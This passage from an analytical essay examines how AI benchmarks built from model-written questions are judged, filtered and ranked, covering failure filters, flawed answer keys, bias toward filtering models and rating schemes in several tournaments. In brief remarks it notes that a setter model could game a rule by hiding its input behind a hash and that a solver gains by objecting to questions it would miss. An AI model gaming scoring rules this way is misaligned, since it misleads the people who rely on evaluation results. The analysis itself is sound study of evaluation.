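That error rate would be a serious problem in a benchmark where most questions are sound. If 100 of 1,000 questions were flawed, the solver would rightly object to about 86 and wrongly object to about 364, so about four in five objections would be mistaken. This was a small model making a single attempt on questions that had passed R-Zero's filter, so a stronger model might do much better. The training loop itself uses a majority of nine attempts. Even so, it is better to use an objection as a reason to recheck a question than as a reason to remove it.

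The objections still helped in training. The setter lost reward when the solver objected to a question in most of its attempts, and the share of the setter's questions that GPT-5.6 Sol rated valid rose from 88% in the first of ten rounds to between 94.5% and 97.5% from the fourth onwards. R-Zero's share fell to 49% over the same ten rounds.

A tournament needs more caution, because the solver gains whenever an objection removes a question it would have missed. An independent judge would have to decide each objection, and the solver would have to be penalized for any that failed. Invalid questions can also be repaired instead of removed. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repair 507 invalid questions in a training set of 1,273 and trained the same model on each version. The model averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics tests after training on the repaired set and 46.5% after training on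 the original.

### When no expert can check the answer

Experts can't always resolve these problems by reading the questions, because they may need days to solve the hardest ones or may not be able to solve them at all. What experts can still check depends on how the builder designs the question.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. In the program game of Miceli Barone and colleagues, it can be very hard to find an input on which two programs give different outputs, but anyone can check such an input by running both programs on it. A person who would never have found the polygon's hidden structure can still read a short program that counts the colourings. With a formal proof, an expert only has to understand the statement, not the proof, though a statement about advanced mathematics can also take effort to understand. CHASE builds a long problem from small steps, which also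 keeps each check short.

When an answer depends on documents, the checker needs access to them more than expertise. Chen, Li and colleagues used a model as their auditor partly because a person would have had to retrace the search through long, specialised texts for every question. The auditor left about 14% of cases unresolved because the evidence didn't support a verdict. Benchmark builders can do the same and drop the unresolved questions, as long as they report how many there were. The dropped questions may include many of the hardest questions that are sound.

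If a model has to judge questions that no person can, its builders can at least measure how often it misses faults they planted themselves. They could damage sound questions, for instance by deleting "empty" from the tank question or changing 60 to 66⅔ in its answer key, and count how many the judge accepts. They should also count how many undamaged questions it rejects.

The invalid questions that Li, Huang and colleagues collected suggest which faults to plant. Of the 1,317 questions, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked necessary information. A setter rewarded for beating the solver may produce other kinds of fault, and a judge's score on planted faults doesn't measure how well it detects those. Planted faults are also probably easier to detect than natural ones, because a person has to understand a question before planting a fault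 in it. The method therefore works worst on questions that are hard to understand, which are the ones that most need checking.

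## Selecting the questions that solvers fail

After a judge has admitted the questions, the builder chooses which ones go into the test. Tournaments keep every admitted question, even one that every solver answers correctly. Fixed benchmarks usually apply a failure filter, as *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) did, because a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help distinguish between the models.

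Keeping only the questions that solvers fail makes a test harder, but some of the added difficulty is spurious. The filter also keeps defective questions, questions that a solver got wrong by bad luck, and questions that hit a weakness particular to those solvers. How many of each it keeps depends on which solvers the builder uses, how many attempts they get, and how many failures the builder requires.

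### Solvers, attempts and thresholds

NanoFlux used about the simplest possible rule, keeping a question if one solver failed it in one attempt. Two benchmarks from 2026, both written by people, use panels of five models.

For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions. A contributor entered a question and its answer, and five leading models each tried the question once. The contributor could submit the question only if at most three models got it right.

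For the benchmark of elementary questions described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind gave five models four attempts each at every draft question. A question passed this step if any model answered it wrong at least once.

The table gives the chance that each rule admits a question with a given solve rate, if that rate is the same for every solver and attempts are independent.

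| Rule | Solve rate 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solver fails once | 90% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| One solver fails four times in a row | 66% | 6% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| At most three of five solvers succeed | Almost always | 81% | 26% | 2% |
| At least one failure in 20 attempts | Always | Almost always | 99% | 64% |

Extra attempts therefore make a filter much stricter if every attempt must fail, and much looser if a single failure is enough.

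The table's figures also hold only if a setter submits each question once. A setter that can resubmit light rewrites of an easy question gets another chance at acceptance each time. Under the Leipzig threshold, a question with an 80% solve rate has a 26% chance of being accepted on one submission and a 70% chance of being accepted at least once in four.

### Failures by chance

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 fairly easy questions with a true solve rate of 80% and 100 hard ones with a solve rate of 10%. If the builder keeps only the questions that the solver fails on one attempt, about 200 easy questions and 90 hard ones remain, so more than two thirds of the supposedly hard test is easy questions. The solver's score on these 290 is zero by construction, but on a second attempt it should get about 160 of the easy ones and 9 of the hard ones right, a score of 58%.

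Another solver with the same ability would also score 58%. If the builder reported the original zero next to that 58%, two equally able solvers would look far apart. So a model used in the filter needs fresh attempts at the questions before anyone compares it with others.

If the builder keeps only the questions that the solver fails four times in a row, one or two of the easy questions remain, along with about 66 of the hard ones. The solver scores 12% on these 67 when retested, which is close to its true solve rate on the hard questions. However, the builder loses the third of the hard questions that the solver got right at least once in four tries.

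Stump and colleagues published enough repeated runs to look for this effect in a real benchmark. After the workshop, the company Surge AI asked three of the five filtering models all 100 questions, 20 times each.

| Model | Correct in the filtering attempt | Average over 20 later attempts | Solved at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 52% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 20% | 40% |
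| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 15% | 44% |

All three models did better on average than in the attempt used to select the questions. The difference is within ordinary variation for Claude, but probably not for GPT-5.5. Judging by how GPT-5.5's results were spread across the questions, a single run should usually land within about six questions of its average, and its 44 in the selection attempt is eight below. Selection is a natural explanation, but Surge AI may also have used different settings. The effect of selection should also be much smaller than in the example, because a question could be included even if GPT-5.5 answered it correctly.

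The repeated runs also show that a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a question. In the first stage of testing, the five models and their predecessors each had one attempt per question, and all ten failed the same 41. Three of the same models then solved 25 of those 41 when they had 20 attempts each. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, because several questions had very few possible answers. But GPT-5.5 solved 48 of the 100 questions on some attempts and failed them on others, so the result of a single attempt at those questions depended partly on luck.

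### A test of occasional failures

Kelly and colleagues selected questions using a rule of one failure in 20 attempts. A chance failure is noise in most tests, but the rule is sensible here because they set out to measure such failures. They wanted questions that models can answer but don't answer every time.

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote the draft questions for Humanity's First Exam. Each question had to test one skill, be easy for a person without special knowledge, and make a model's failure look absurd. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a photograph of a neon sign. The selection rule left 321 drafts, and the finished benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of one of these drafts and three variants that change the wording,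 objects or layout but keep the logic. At least three of four human raters had to answer the original draft correctly.

The main score is much stricter than the filter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, but they averaged 85.8% on the main score.

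The scores suggest that the models' errors aren't independent. If they were, small error rates like these could compound until a model fails most multi-step tasks, as Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly. With independent errors it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time ($0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$), but it did so for 92.4% of the families. Its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families that it gets wrong fairly often. Kelly and colleagues' breakdown also suggests that errors are concentrated, with 73% of all the models' wrong answers coming from visual perception.

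Repeated attempts on close variants are useful because one attempt per question would have given the same 97.8% whether GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly unreliable at everything or very unreliable at a few things.

The high single-attempt scores also limit how many answer keys can be wrong. At most 2.2% of the keys, or about 12 of the 544, could be ones that GPT-6.2 Astra never matches. Ambiguous questions could still cause some of the inconsistency.

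### How filtering concentrates defects

Flawed questions are very likely to pass a filter that keeps only the questions a solver fails. Suppose a judge admits 10,000 questions, of which 3% are flawed, a figure at the low end of the error rates that people found in the CHASE and AutoBencher questions. If the solver fails 95% of the flawed questions and 10% of the sound ones, the filter keeps 285 flawed questions and 970 sound ones, so 23% of the test is flawed.

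With a stronger solver that fails only 1% of the sound questions, the filter still keeps 285 flawed questions but only 97 sound ones, so 75% of the test is flawed. The flawed share rises because the new solver can answer more of the sound questions, even though the setter and judge are no worse.

If a share $d$ of the admitted questions is flawed and the solver fails a share $f$ of the sound ones, the flawed share after filtering is

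$$\frac{0.95d}{0.95d + (1-d)f}.$$

Once the solver's failure rate on sound questions, $f$, falls to about the original defect rate, half of the finished test is flawed. To keep the flawed share at 5%, the builder can tolerate about one flawed question in 180 before filtering when $f$ is 10%, but only about one in 1,800 when $f$ is 1%. Each tenfold improvement in the solver therefore requires checking that lets through a tenth as many flawed questions, unless the setter's sound questions get harder at the same rate.

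Requiring the solver to fail a question more times raises the share of flawed questions in the test. Adding 34 flawed questions to the earlier pool of 1,100 makes 3% of the pool flawed. If the builder keeps every question the solver fails once, about 10% of the resulting test is flawed. If the solver has to fail four times in a row, the share rises to about 29%, because this removes the easy questions that the solver failed once through bad luck but keeps most of the flawed ones.

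Filtering first does make checking more efficient. In the example with 10,000 questions, a reviewer who waits until after the filter reads only 1,255 questions, which include 285 of the 300 flawed ones. If the reviewer catches four out of five of those, the flawed share falls from 23% to under 6%. With the stronger solver, 37% of the remaining questions would still be flawed after the same review.

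The Leipzig mathematicians did much of their checking after the filter. Contributors wrote out a full solution only after the models had failed to answer the question well enough, and in several cases writing it out exposed a mistake in the recorded answer. This order saves work on questions that are too easy, but it also makes a question with a wrong recorded answer more likely to pass the filter.

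After the workshop, a review by AI models flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. The contributors revised 12 questions, mostly in small ways, and the organisers removed three. Later test runs led to four more corrected answers, three of which were changed to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Counting the three removals and four wrong answers, roughly 7% of the questions had serious faults, even though specialists wrote them and could read each other's questions. It is unclear how much the filter raised that figure, because finding out would require an audit of the questions it rejected.

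A lower limit, which keeps a question only if at least one solver, but not too many, matches the key, can remove wrong keys, but in Leipzig it would have discarded many of the hardest sound questions to remove a few bad ones. It would have cut the 41 questions that no model solved in the first stage, and by September 2026 at least one model had matched the final key on each of 40 of them. Stump and colleagues instead asked question writers to review their questions again if they were still unsolved after the third stage, which seems a better use of the same evidence.

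An older experiment shows defects, or something close to them, accumulating as the filter gets stronger. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing language tests with 18 different models as the adversary. They adapted a method called AFLite, a relative of the procedure behind SWAG that removes whole questions instead of replacing wrong options:

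1. Adapt the adversary to the task with a small share of the training examples, and use it to turn every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random part of the training examples.
3. Remove the test questions that most of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until a round removes very few.

Five crowd workers had labelled each question in two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, so Phang and colleagues could measure how much people agreed about the questions that survived. Agreement on these questions was lower when the adversary was stronger. The questions removed in the first round had high agreement whichever adversary removed them.

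Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because a question may be ambiguous, or hard enough that careless workers get it wrong. But scoring a model against the majority label makes little sense when people reasonably disagree, and the filter increases the share of such questions in the test.

### Bias against the filtering model

Suppose models A and B each consistently fail 100 of 1,000 sound questions, with 50 questions in common. The models are equally good, but if the builder keeps only the questions A failed, A scores 0% on the resulting test and B scores 50%. Retesting A won't change this, because its failures weren't due to chance.

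Phang and colleagues found this bias in their filtered tests. They trained the scored models separately from the adversaries, so no model faced a filter based on its own earlier answers. Even so, when the adversary and the scored model started from the same pretrained model, the scored model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

The rankings were also unstable in general. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Scores on the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI lay between about 35% and 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so a few questions could reorder the models. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scores being so close together and would occur even with an unbiased filter.

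A smaller comparison used questions that people had written to fool a live model. RoBERTa-large, the target in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, scored well below chance on those rounds even after Phang and colleagues retrained it on other data. Most other models scored at about chance. This evidence is more limited because there were few such datasets to study.

Phang and colleagues suggest using several adversaries at once, which should spread the disadvantage among them, though they point out that the filter would still favour questions with disputed labels. In the example above, keeping every question that A or B fails gives a test of 150 questions on which both score 33%. This treats A and B equally but can still put them at a disadvantage to other models. A third model that is just as good, and shares 50 failures with A and 50 with B, including 30 common to all three,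 would score 53%.

*ArenaBencher* puts several adversaries into a loop with a machine setter. Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, start from an existing benchmark and rewrite each question as follows:

1. GPT-4o describes the ability that the original question tests.
2. It writes five new questions with answers that are meant to test the same ability.
3. GPT-4o, now as the judge, removes those it considers invalid.
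4. Three of six small open models attempt the remaining questions, and a program averages how badly they do on each.
5. The three questions that cause the most trouble become examples for the setter in the next round.

After three rounds, the question that the models did worst on replaces the original. The program chooses the three models at random but favours those it has used least, so that all six have about equal influence.

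Rewriting GSM8K's arithmetic questions lowered the six models' average score from 71% to 38%, compared with 47% when only one model at a time provided the feedback. This is reasonable evidence that feedback from several models exposes weaknesses that more models share. Choosing by the average of three results also reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky answer.

The evidence on fairness is much weaker than it looks. Liu, Dineen and colleagues report a fairness score and a separability score for every benchmark. Separability is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of all six models. Fairness is 100% minus the average distance between a model's share of failures and the mean share. A model's share of failures is 100% minus its accuracy, so the two distances are identical and the two scores must add up to 100%. Apart from rounding, the reported scores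 do. The original GSM8K has a fairness of 84.8% and a separability of 15.2%, and the version with three feedback models has 87.8% and 12.2%.

No benchmark can therefore improve on both measures. A test on which every model gets the same score is perfectly fair by this definition but useless for comparing models. Bias against a filtering model could even raise the fairness score, if that model would otherwise have scored highest. Scoring models that provided no feedback would test for this bias more directly. All six models in the results provided feedback, so a seventh might score considerably higher on the new questions.

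Scores on GSM8K fell by very different amounts. Llama-3.2-3B dropped 48 percentage points, from 74% to 26%, while Mistral-7B dropped 13, from 52% to 39%, and rose from fifth place to third. The Llama model may have been trained on more of the original questions, which would have inflated its original score in the way that rewriting is supposed to prevent. Or the new questions may happen to suit Mistral. The six models' scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

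Choosing the most difficult of five candidates also makes flawed questions more likely to be selected. If 3% of the candidates that passed the judge were flawed, and a flawed candidate was always the most difficult of its five, about 14% of the final questions would be flawed. Three human annotators checked 100 of the rewritten GSM8K questions and found 96 correct, so the real share of flawed questions is lower, though a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from about 1% to 10%. One flawed question asked for a comparison of speed and distance but couldn't be solved because the time limit was missing. Even the best model failed 41% of the rewritten questions, and a flaw rate of about 4% can explain only a small part of that.

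The panel for *Humanity's First Exam* had a subtler imbalance, with two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then scored highest, with 92.4% against 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The panel may not be the reason, since the scored models are newer than the filtering models and may not share their weaknesses, and OpenAI's may just be better at reading pictures. The panel's effect would be easy to check by scoring each company's models without the questions that only its own older models had failed.

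### What happens over repeated rounds

The filter described so far runs once, or a few times against the same models. Some projects, such as Adversarial NLI, repeat the whole cycle with a solver trained on the earlier failures. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) works out what this can achieve under favourable assumptions. It studies whether the cycle produces better models, not whether it ranks them correctly.

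They assume a fixed population of cases that matter, each with one of two labels, and that some model in the class being trained could label all of them correctly. In each round, the model builders get within a small error $\epsilon$ of the best possible result on the current collection. The annotators then find every case in the population that the new model gets wrong, which no real annotators could do. The next collection mixes the starting data with all failures found so far, and the final answer is a majority vote of the models from every round.

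If $\epsilon$ is 1% and the starting data represent the population well, the first model is wrong on at most 1% of cases. The annotators return these cases, which make up half of the next collection. A second model that is wrong on only 1% of that collection can be wrong on at most 2% of the returned cases, so the two models share mistakes on at most 0.02% of the population. A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. Adding up the possible overlaps for all three pairs gives an error of at most 0.11%, about a ninth of the first model's maximum. In general, the error after three rounds is on the order of $\epsilon^2$.

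More rounds may not improve on this. As failures accumulate, each old batch becomes a smaller part of the collection, so a new model can get it wrong again without exceeding the 1% error it is allowed. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of extra rounds, and no way of weighting the batches or the votes, can guarantee an error below $\epsilon^2/8$.

This result describes the worst case, so the researchers also ran simulations. They took an image dataset and a language dataset, kept only the examples that a base model had classified correctly (which made a perfect score possible), and repeatedly trained new models with more weight on earlier mistakes. The error did not reach zero in any of the 100 runs on the image data or the 50 on the language data. Runs that began badly tended to stay bad, so continuing them didn't help.

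A more elaborate design reduces the guaranteed error to the order of $\epsilon^3$. The organisers run a three-round cycle, combine its models by majority vote, collect the combined model's failures, and use them to start the next three-round cycle. But the design needs three such cycles, which means nine rounds of collecting and training done one after another, and Shirali and colleagues doubt that a deeper design would be practical.

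Wrong labels worsen the result, for the same reason as in a single filter. Suppose 3% of the population has random labels. Any model will be wrong on about half of these cases, or 1.5% of the population. If it is also wrong on 1% of everything else, about 60% of the failures that the annotators find will come from random labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that when random labels are more common than $\epsilon$, they eventually make up a substantial share of the collection, and models trained on it may get worse at the ordinary cases.

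A machine setter violates the theory's assumptions, mostly in ways that make things harder. It samples a few of the solver's failures instead of finding all of them, and it invents questions instead of drawing them from a fixed population. A setter that drifts towards strange questions could find failures in every round while the solver makes no progress on the cases that matter.

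## Ranking models that both write and answer questions

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions, so raw scores can be compared. In a tournament, each model usually answers everyone's questions except its own, so no two models answer the same set. Suppose three equally able models, A, B and C, write 30 questions each, and solvers get 60% of A's questions right and 90% of B's and C's. A answers only easy questions and scores 90%, while B and C each answer one hard set and one easy set and score 75%. A finishes 15 points ahead because it doesn't have to answer its own questions.

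The advantage shrinks as more models are compared. With 19 models, one of which writes hard questions, it is less than two points, but the best solvers' scores often differ by less than that.

### Putting solvers and questions on one scale

Xu and colleagues correct for this in MathDuels with a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for intelligence and school tests. Each solver has an ability $s$ and each question a difficulty $d$, both on the same scale. The solver's chance of success depends only on the difference:

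$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-d)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the solver's chance of success is one half. To get numbers that look like chess ratings, Xu and colleagues multiply the scale by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174. For a solver 400 points above a question, $s - d = \ln 10$, so $e^{-(s-d)}$ is one tenth and the chance of success is $1/(1 + 0.1)$, or 10 in 11. At 200 points the chance is 76%, and at 800 it is 99%.

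A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely. In the example with three models, B and C do worse on A's questions than on each other's, so the program gives A's questions a higher difficulty and A's lead disappears. The results determine only the differences between values, so one value has to be fixed by hand. MathDuels sets the solver rating of Grok 4.1 Fast to 1500.

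An attempt is most informative when its result is hard to predict. One question at a solver's own level gives about as much information about its ability as three questions that are 400 points easier, or 25 that are 800 points easier.

If every solver answers a question correctly, its estimated difficulty would keep falling without limit, because each lower value fits the results slightly better. Xu and colleagues prevent this by adding a mild penalty for extreme difficulties. The results still show that the question is easy, but the penalty largely determines how easy. This matters because a setter's rating is the average difficulty of its questions, and 39% of the valid problems were solved by every solver. It would be useful to know how much the setter ratings change under a different penalty.

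Rasch's formula also does not account for defective questions. If every model fails a question because its answer key is wrong, the formula rates the question as very hard, which raises the setter's average.

### Elo and TrueSkill

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve for a match between two players. In LivingArena, Chen and colleagues start every model at 1500 and update both ratings after each match:

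$$\text{new rating} = \text{old rating} + 32 \times (\text{result} - \text{expected result}).$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. A model rated 400 points above its opponent gains 3 points if it wins and loses 29 if it loses.

With this kind of updating, the order of the matches matters. If two equal models win one match each, the winner of the later match finishes about 3 points ahead, because its earlier loss had made it the slight underdog. Giving recent results more weight suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years. A model's strength doesn't change during a tournament, so it is better to fit all the results at once. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which applies Rasch's formula to pairs of players. Chen and colleagues also use it in a larger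 tournament of 18 models.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live, keeps an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Everyone starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. A surprising result changes the estimate, especially when the uncertainty is large, so a newcomer's estimate quickly approaches their true skill. Results that match expectations reduce the uncertainty.

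*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) uses TrueSkill to compare every pair of models on every question. With six models, one question produces 15 comparisons. TrueSkill treats them as independent evidence, but a quirk in the question affects all 15, so its uncertainty estimates are probably too small.

### Good solvers and good setters

MathDuels had 19 entrants, counting the same model at high and low reasoning effort as two. Each wrote 30 problems, five in each of six fields. Each of the 559 valid problems went to 18 solvers, for a total of 10,062 results. The combined rating is the average of the solver and setter ratings. The table shows some of the entrants, at high effort unless marked otherwise.

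| Model | Solver | Setter | Combined | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 | 2–6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1932 | 1254 | 1593 | 4–12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 7–14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 | 16–19 |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it was easily the best setter. Solvers got only 62.9% of its problems right. Across all 19 entrants, the rank correlation between solver and setter ratings was about 0.6. Grok 4.20 was seventh as a solver but last as a setter, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was last as a solver but eighth as a setter.

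Xu and colleagues conclude that solving and setting problems are partly separate abilities. That is likely, but some of the apparent separation must be noise, because each setter rating is based on at most 30 problems. Two random samples of problems from the same setter could have quite different average difficulties, which would weaken the correlation between setter and solver ratings even if the two abilities matched perfectly.

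To find each model's possible ranks, Xu and colleagues recalculate the ratings 10,000 times on random resamples of each setter's problems. They then work out how high or low each model could rank if every other model's rating fell at whichever end of its interval would move that model furthest. This cautious method makes the ranges wider than they need to be. The average distance between a model's best and worst rank is five places out of 19, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be anywhere from fourth to twelfth. Xu and colleagues call the top two a clear group, but GPT-5.4's range reaches third place and GPT-5.2's reaches second.

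They also prevent a problem with a wrong key from raising the setter's rating, as long as the verifier notices the error. When the verifier corrects a key, they cap the problem's difficulty at the average difficulty of the problems that the setter keyed correctly. If that average is 1300, a wrongly keyed problem with a difficulty of 1900 counts as 1300 and leaves the rating unchanged, while one with a difficulty of 1000 counts as 1000 and lowers it.

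Invalid problems don't count toward the average, so a setter that writes one only wastes a problem. An ambiguous problem can therefore raise the setter's rating if the verifier misses the flaw, with little penalty if the verifier catches it. In LivingArena, by contrast, the setter loses a point for a rejected question.

### Does the difficulty grow with the entrants?

Xu and colleagues argue that a tournament like theirs can't saturate the way a fixed test does, because stronger newcomers write harder problems. As evidence, they use results from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5, the three best solvers apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which they describe as the newest entrants. Of the problems written by the two newcomers, 27.6% went unsolved by at least one of the three solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems from the other 17 entrants.

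The paper gives the number of newcomers' problems as 275, and its later version repeats this, but two models with 30 problems each can't have written more than 60. The percentages do fit the tournament, since 16 out of 58 is 27.6% and 40 out of the other 501 is 8.0%. If 58 is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the newcomers is about 18% to 40%, still far above 8%.

The newcomers' problems were harder, but that may have had little to do with the models being new. A chart caption in the paper calls Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the two *strongest* newcomers. MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-5.4 mini both came out in March 2026, a month after Gemini 3.1 Pro, but ranked no higher than 14th and 9th as setters, respectively. The comparison mostly shows that the two best setters wrote harder problems than the others.

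The newcomers' problems were also not very hard for the older solvers. A problem counts if any one of the three fails to solve it, so on average each still solved between 72% and 91% of the newcomers' problems. The tournament will stay difficult only if setters improve at least as fast as solvers. Xu and colleagues could check whether they do by running successive tournaments, each with the newest setters and solvers, and tracking whether the share of problems that everyone solves rises or falls from the present 39%.

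### Models that probe each other's weaknesses

LivingArena's setters see how their opponent answered earlier questions and can aim at its weak points. Ten models met in all 45 possible pairs, with four games per pair. In each game, both models wrote ten questions for the other, which makes 3,600 questions, or 360 from each setter. Seven of the ten models show the main patterns:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Hits as setter | Rejected as setter | Accuracy as solver | Elo |
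|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 23.1% | 9.7% | 98.6% | 1688 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 20.0% | 8.1% | 97.4% | 1656 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | High | 5.3% | 13.1% | 97.6% | 1551 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 4.4% | 30.0% | 91.3% | 1492 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.6% | 17.8% | 84.7% | 1430 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 6.7% | 22.2% | 66.6% | 1322 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 3.1% | 20.8% | 64.7% | 1320 |

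Here too, good solvers are not always good setters. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the second most accurate solver, but its questions rarely stumped other models. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3% of the questions it was given but finished last as a setter because the judges rejected so many of the questions it wrote. Small differences in accuracy don't mean much, since each model answered roughly 300 admitted questions and one percentage point is about three questions.

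The reasoning settings make the lower half of the table hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 ran with no reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the minimum, and they were the least accurate solvers by 18 points. At high effort, GPT-5.2 came third in MathDuels. MathDuels also shows how much effort can matter for a single model: Gemini 3 Flash's solver rating was 1944 at high effort and 1264 at low effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more than 400 points in both roles. Chen and colleagues point out that the labels follow each company's own interface and don't form a common scale. (GPT-5.5's first place is safe from this objection, since it beat models on high while running on medium.)

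In the 18-model tournament, GPT-5.4 came 16th, even though it was the best solver in MathDuels and won The Token Games. Chen and colleagues list reasoning settings only for the ten models in the main tournament, but if GPT-5.4 also ran without reasoning, that would probably explain its low rank.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a solver's failure on a question reveals a lasting weakness in that subject. They used the first two games between each pair of models to find subjects in which a solver had failed, then looked at new questions in the last two games. When the same setter returned to one of these subjects, the solver failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% in subjects where it hadn't failed before. When a different setter wrote the questions, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%.

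They interpret this as evidence of real weaknesses in particular subjects, not just of isolated hard questions. The result with a different setter makes one setter's quirks an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish that the weaknesses belong to particular subjects, because solvers also differ in overall ability. A solver that fails a third of all questions will have earlier failures in most subjects and will keep failing, so it contributes heavily to the 18.3%, while a solver that almost never fails contributes mostly to the 3.6%.

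The ten solvers' overall accuracies give an estimate of the size of this effect. If each solver were equally good in every subject and had answered three questions from a given setter in each, subjects with an earlier failure would have a later failure rate of about 22%, and the others about 8%. Differences in overall strength could therefore produce much of the observed gap. The observed ratio with a different setter is about five to one, compared with roughly three to one in this calculation, so solvers probably have some weaknesses in particular subjects as well. Comparing strong and weak subjects within each solver would better separate the two explanations.

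### Agreement with other leaderboards

If a tournament measures general ability, its ranking should resemble other rankings of the same models. LivingArena's ranking mostly doesn't. Its rank correlation is 0.41 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and 0.31 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correlation is −0.02 with Auto-Arena, where two models answer the same question, criticise each other and revise their answers before a panel of models picks a winner.

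Chen and colleagues see the low figures as a sign that LivingArena measures an ability the others miss, that of writing a valid question that exposes an opponent's weakness. But LivingArena's solver accuracy, which leaves out question writing, agrees with the other leaderboards less than the combined rating does, when it should agree more if they are right. Its rank correlation with MMLU-Pro is only 0.03 among the six models with MMLU-Pro scores, and its correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.16 among all ten. At least part of the disagreement must therefore come from the questions LivingArena's solvers received, the grading or chance.

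These correlations may well be due to chance. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with ten, about 0.65. None of the correlations is close to these thresholds, but the true agreement could still be fairly strong.

The comparison with Auto-Arena is more favorable to LivingArena. The correlation rises to 0.55 on the part of Auto-Arena where the panel had a reference answer, and is −0.24 on the rest. Without a reference answer, the panel may have been choosing the better debater.

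The Token Games gives quite different results. The setter writes a short program that returns true or false and must supply an input that makes it return true. The solver looks for any input that works. The solver scores if the setter's input fails, the setter scores if only the setter's input works, and nobody scores if both work. A computer checks every answer, so the game needs no judges. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among 18 entrants for about $2,400. The entrants' ratings correlate at 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.77 with GPQA Diamond (a test of graduate-level science), 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro (a programming test) and 0.84 with ARC-AGI-2, which predates the game-like test in the first section.

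Checking answers by program probably improves agreement with other benchmarks, but including a wider range of models also raises it. The Token Games includes GPT-4o, which scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, alongside models that scored above 40%. Almost any sensible test would rank GPT-4o below those models. Among the five highest-rated models, the correlation is only 0.1 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3 with ARC-AGI-2. Five models are too few to prove anything, but a new benchmark is most needed to separate models at this level.

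Checking answers with a program doesn't show whether a puzzle is worth solving. GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds as a setter, far more than the best setter in LivingArena. The scoring rule alone wouldn't stop a setter from hiding its input behind a function like SHA-3-256, the trap described earlier, so interpreting a high win rate requires examining the puzzles.

### Weak setters and strong solvers

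In Gould and colleagues' tournament, a setter model writes a short Python program and solver models predict its output. Running the program gives the right answer, and the setter adds nine wrong ones. Each time a solver attempts a question, it sees the right answer and three of the wrong ones, newly chosen and shuffled, because the choice and order of options affect how often a model succeeds. In each of 50 rounds, the setter has up to three tries to write a working program that differs enough from its earlier ones.

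Each model keeps answering a question until the estimated standard error of its success rate falls to 5 percentage points. That estimate is zero whenever all the answers so far are right, so a lucky start ends the process early. If the program first checks after five answers, a model with a true success rate of 80% would score 100% about a third of the time.

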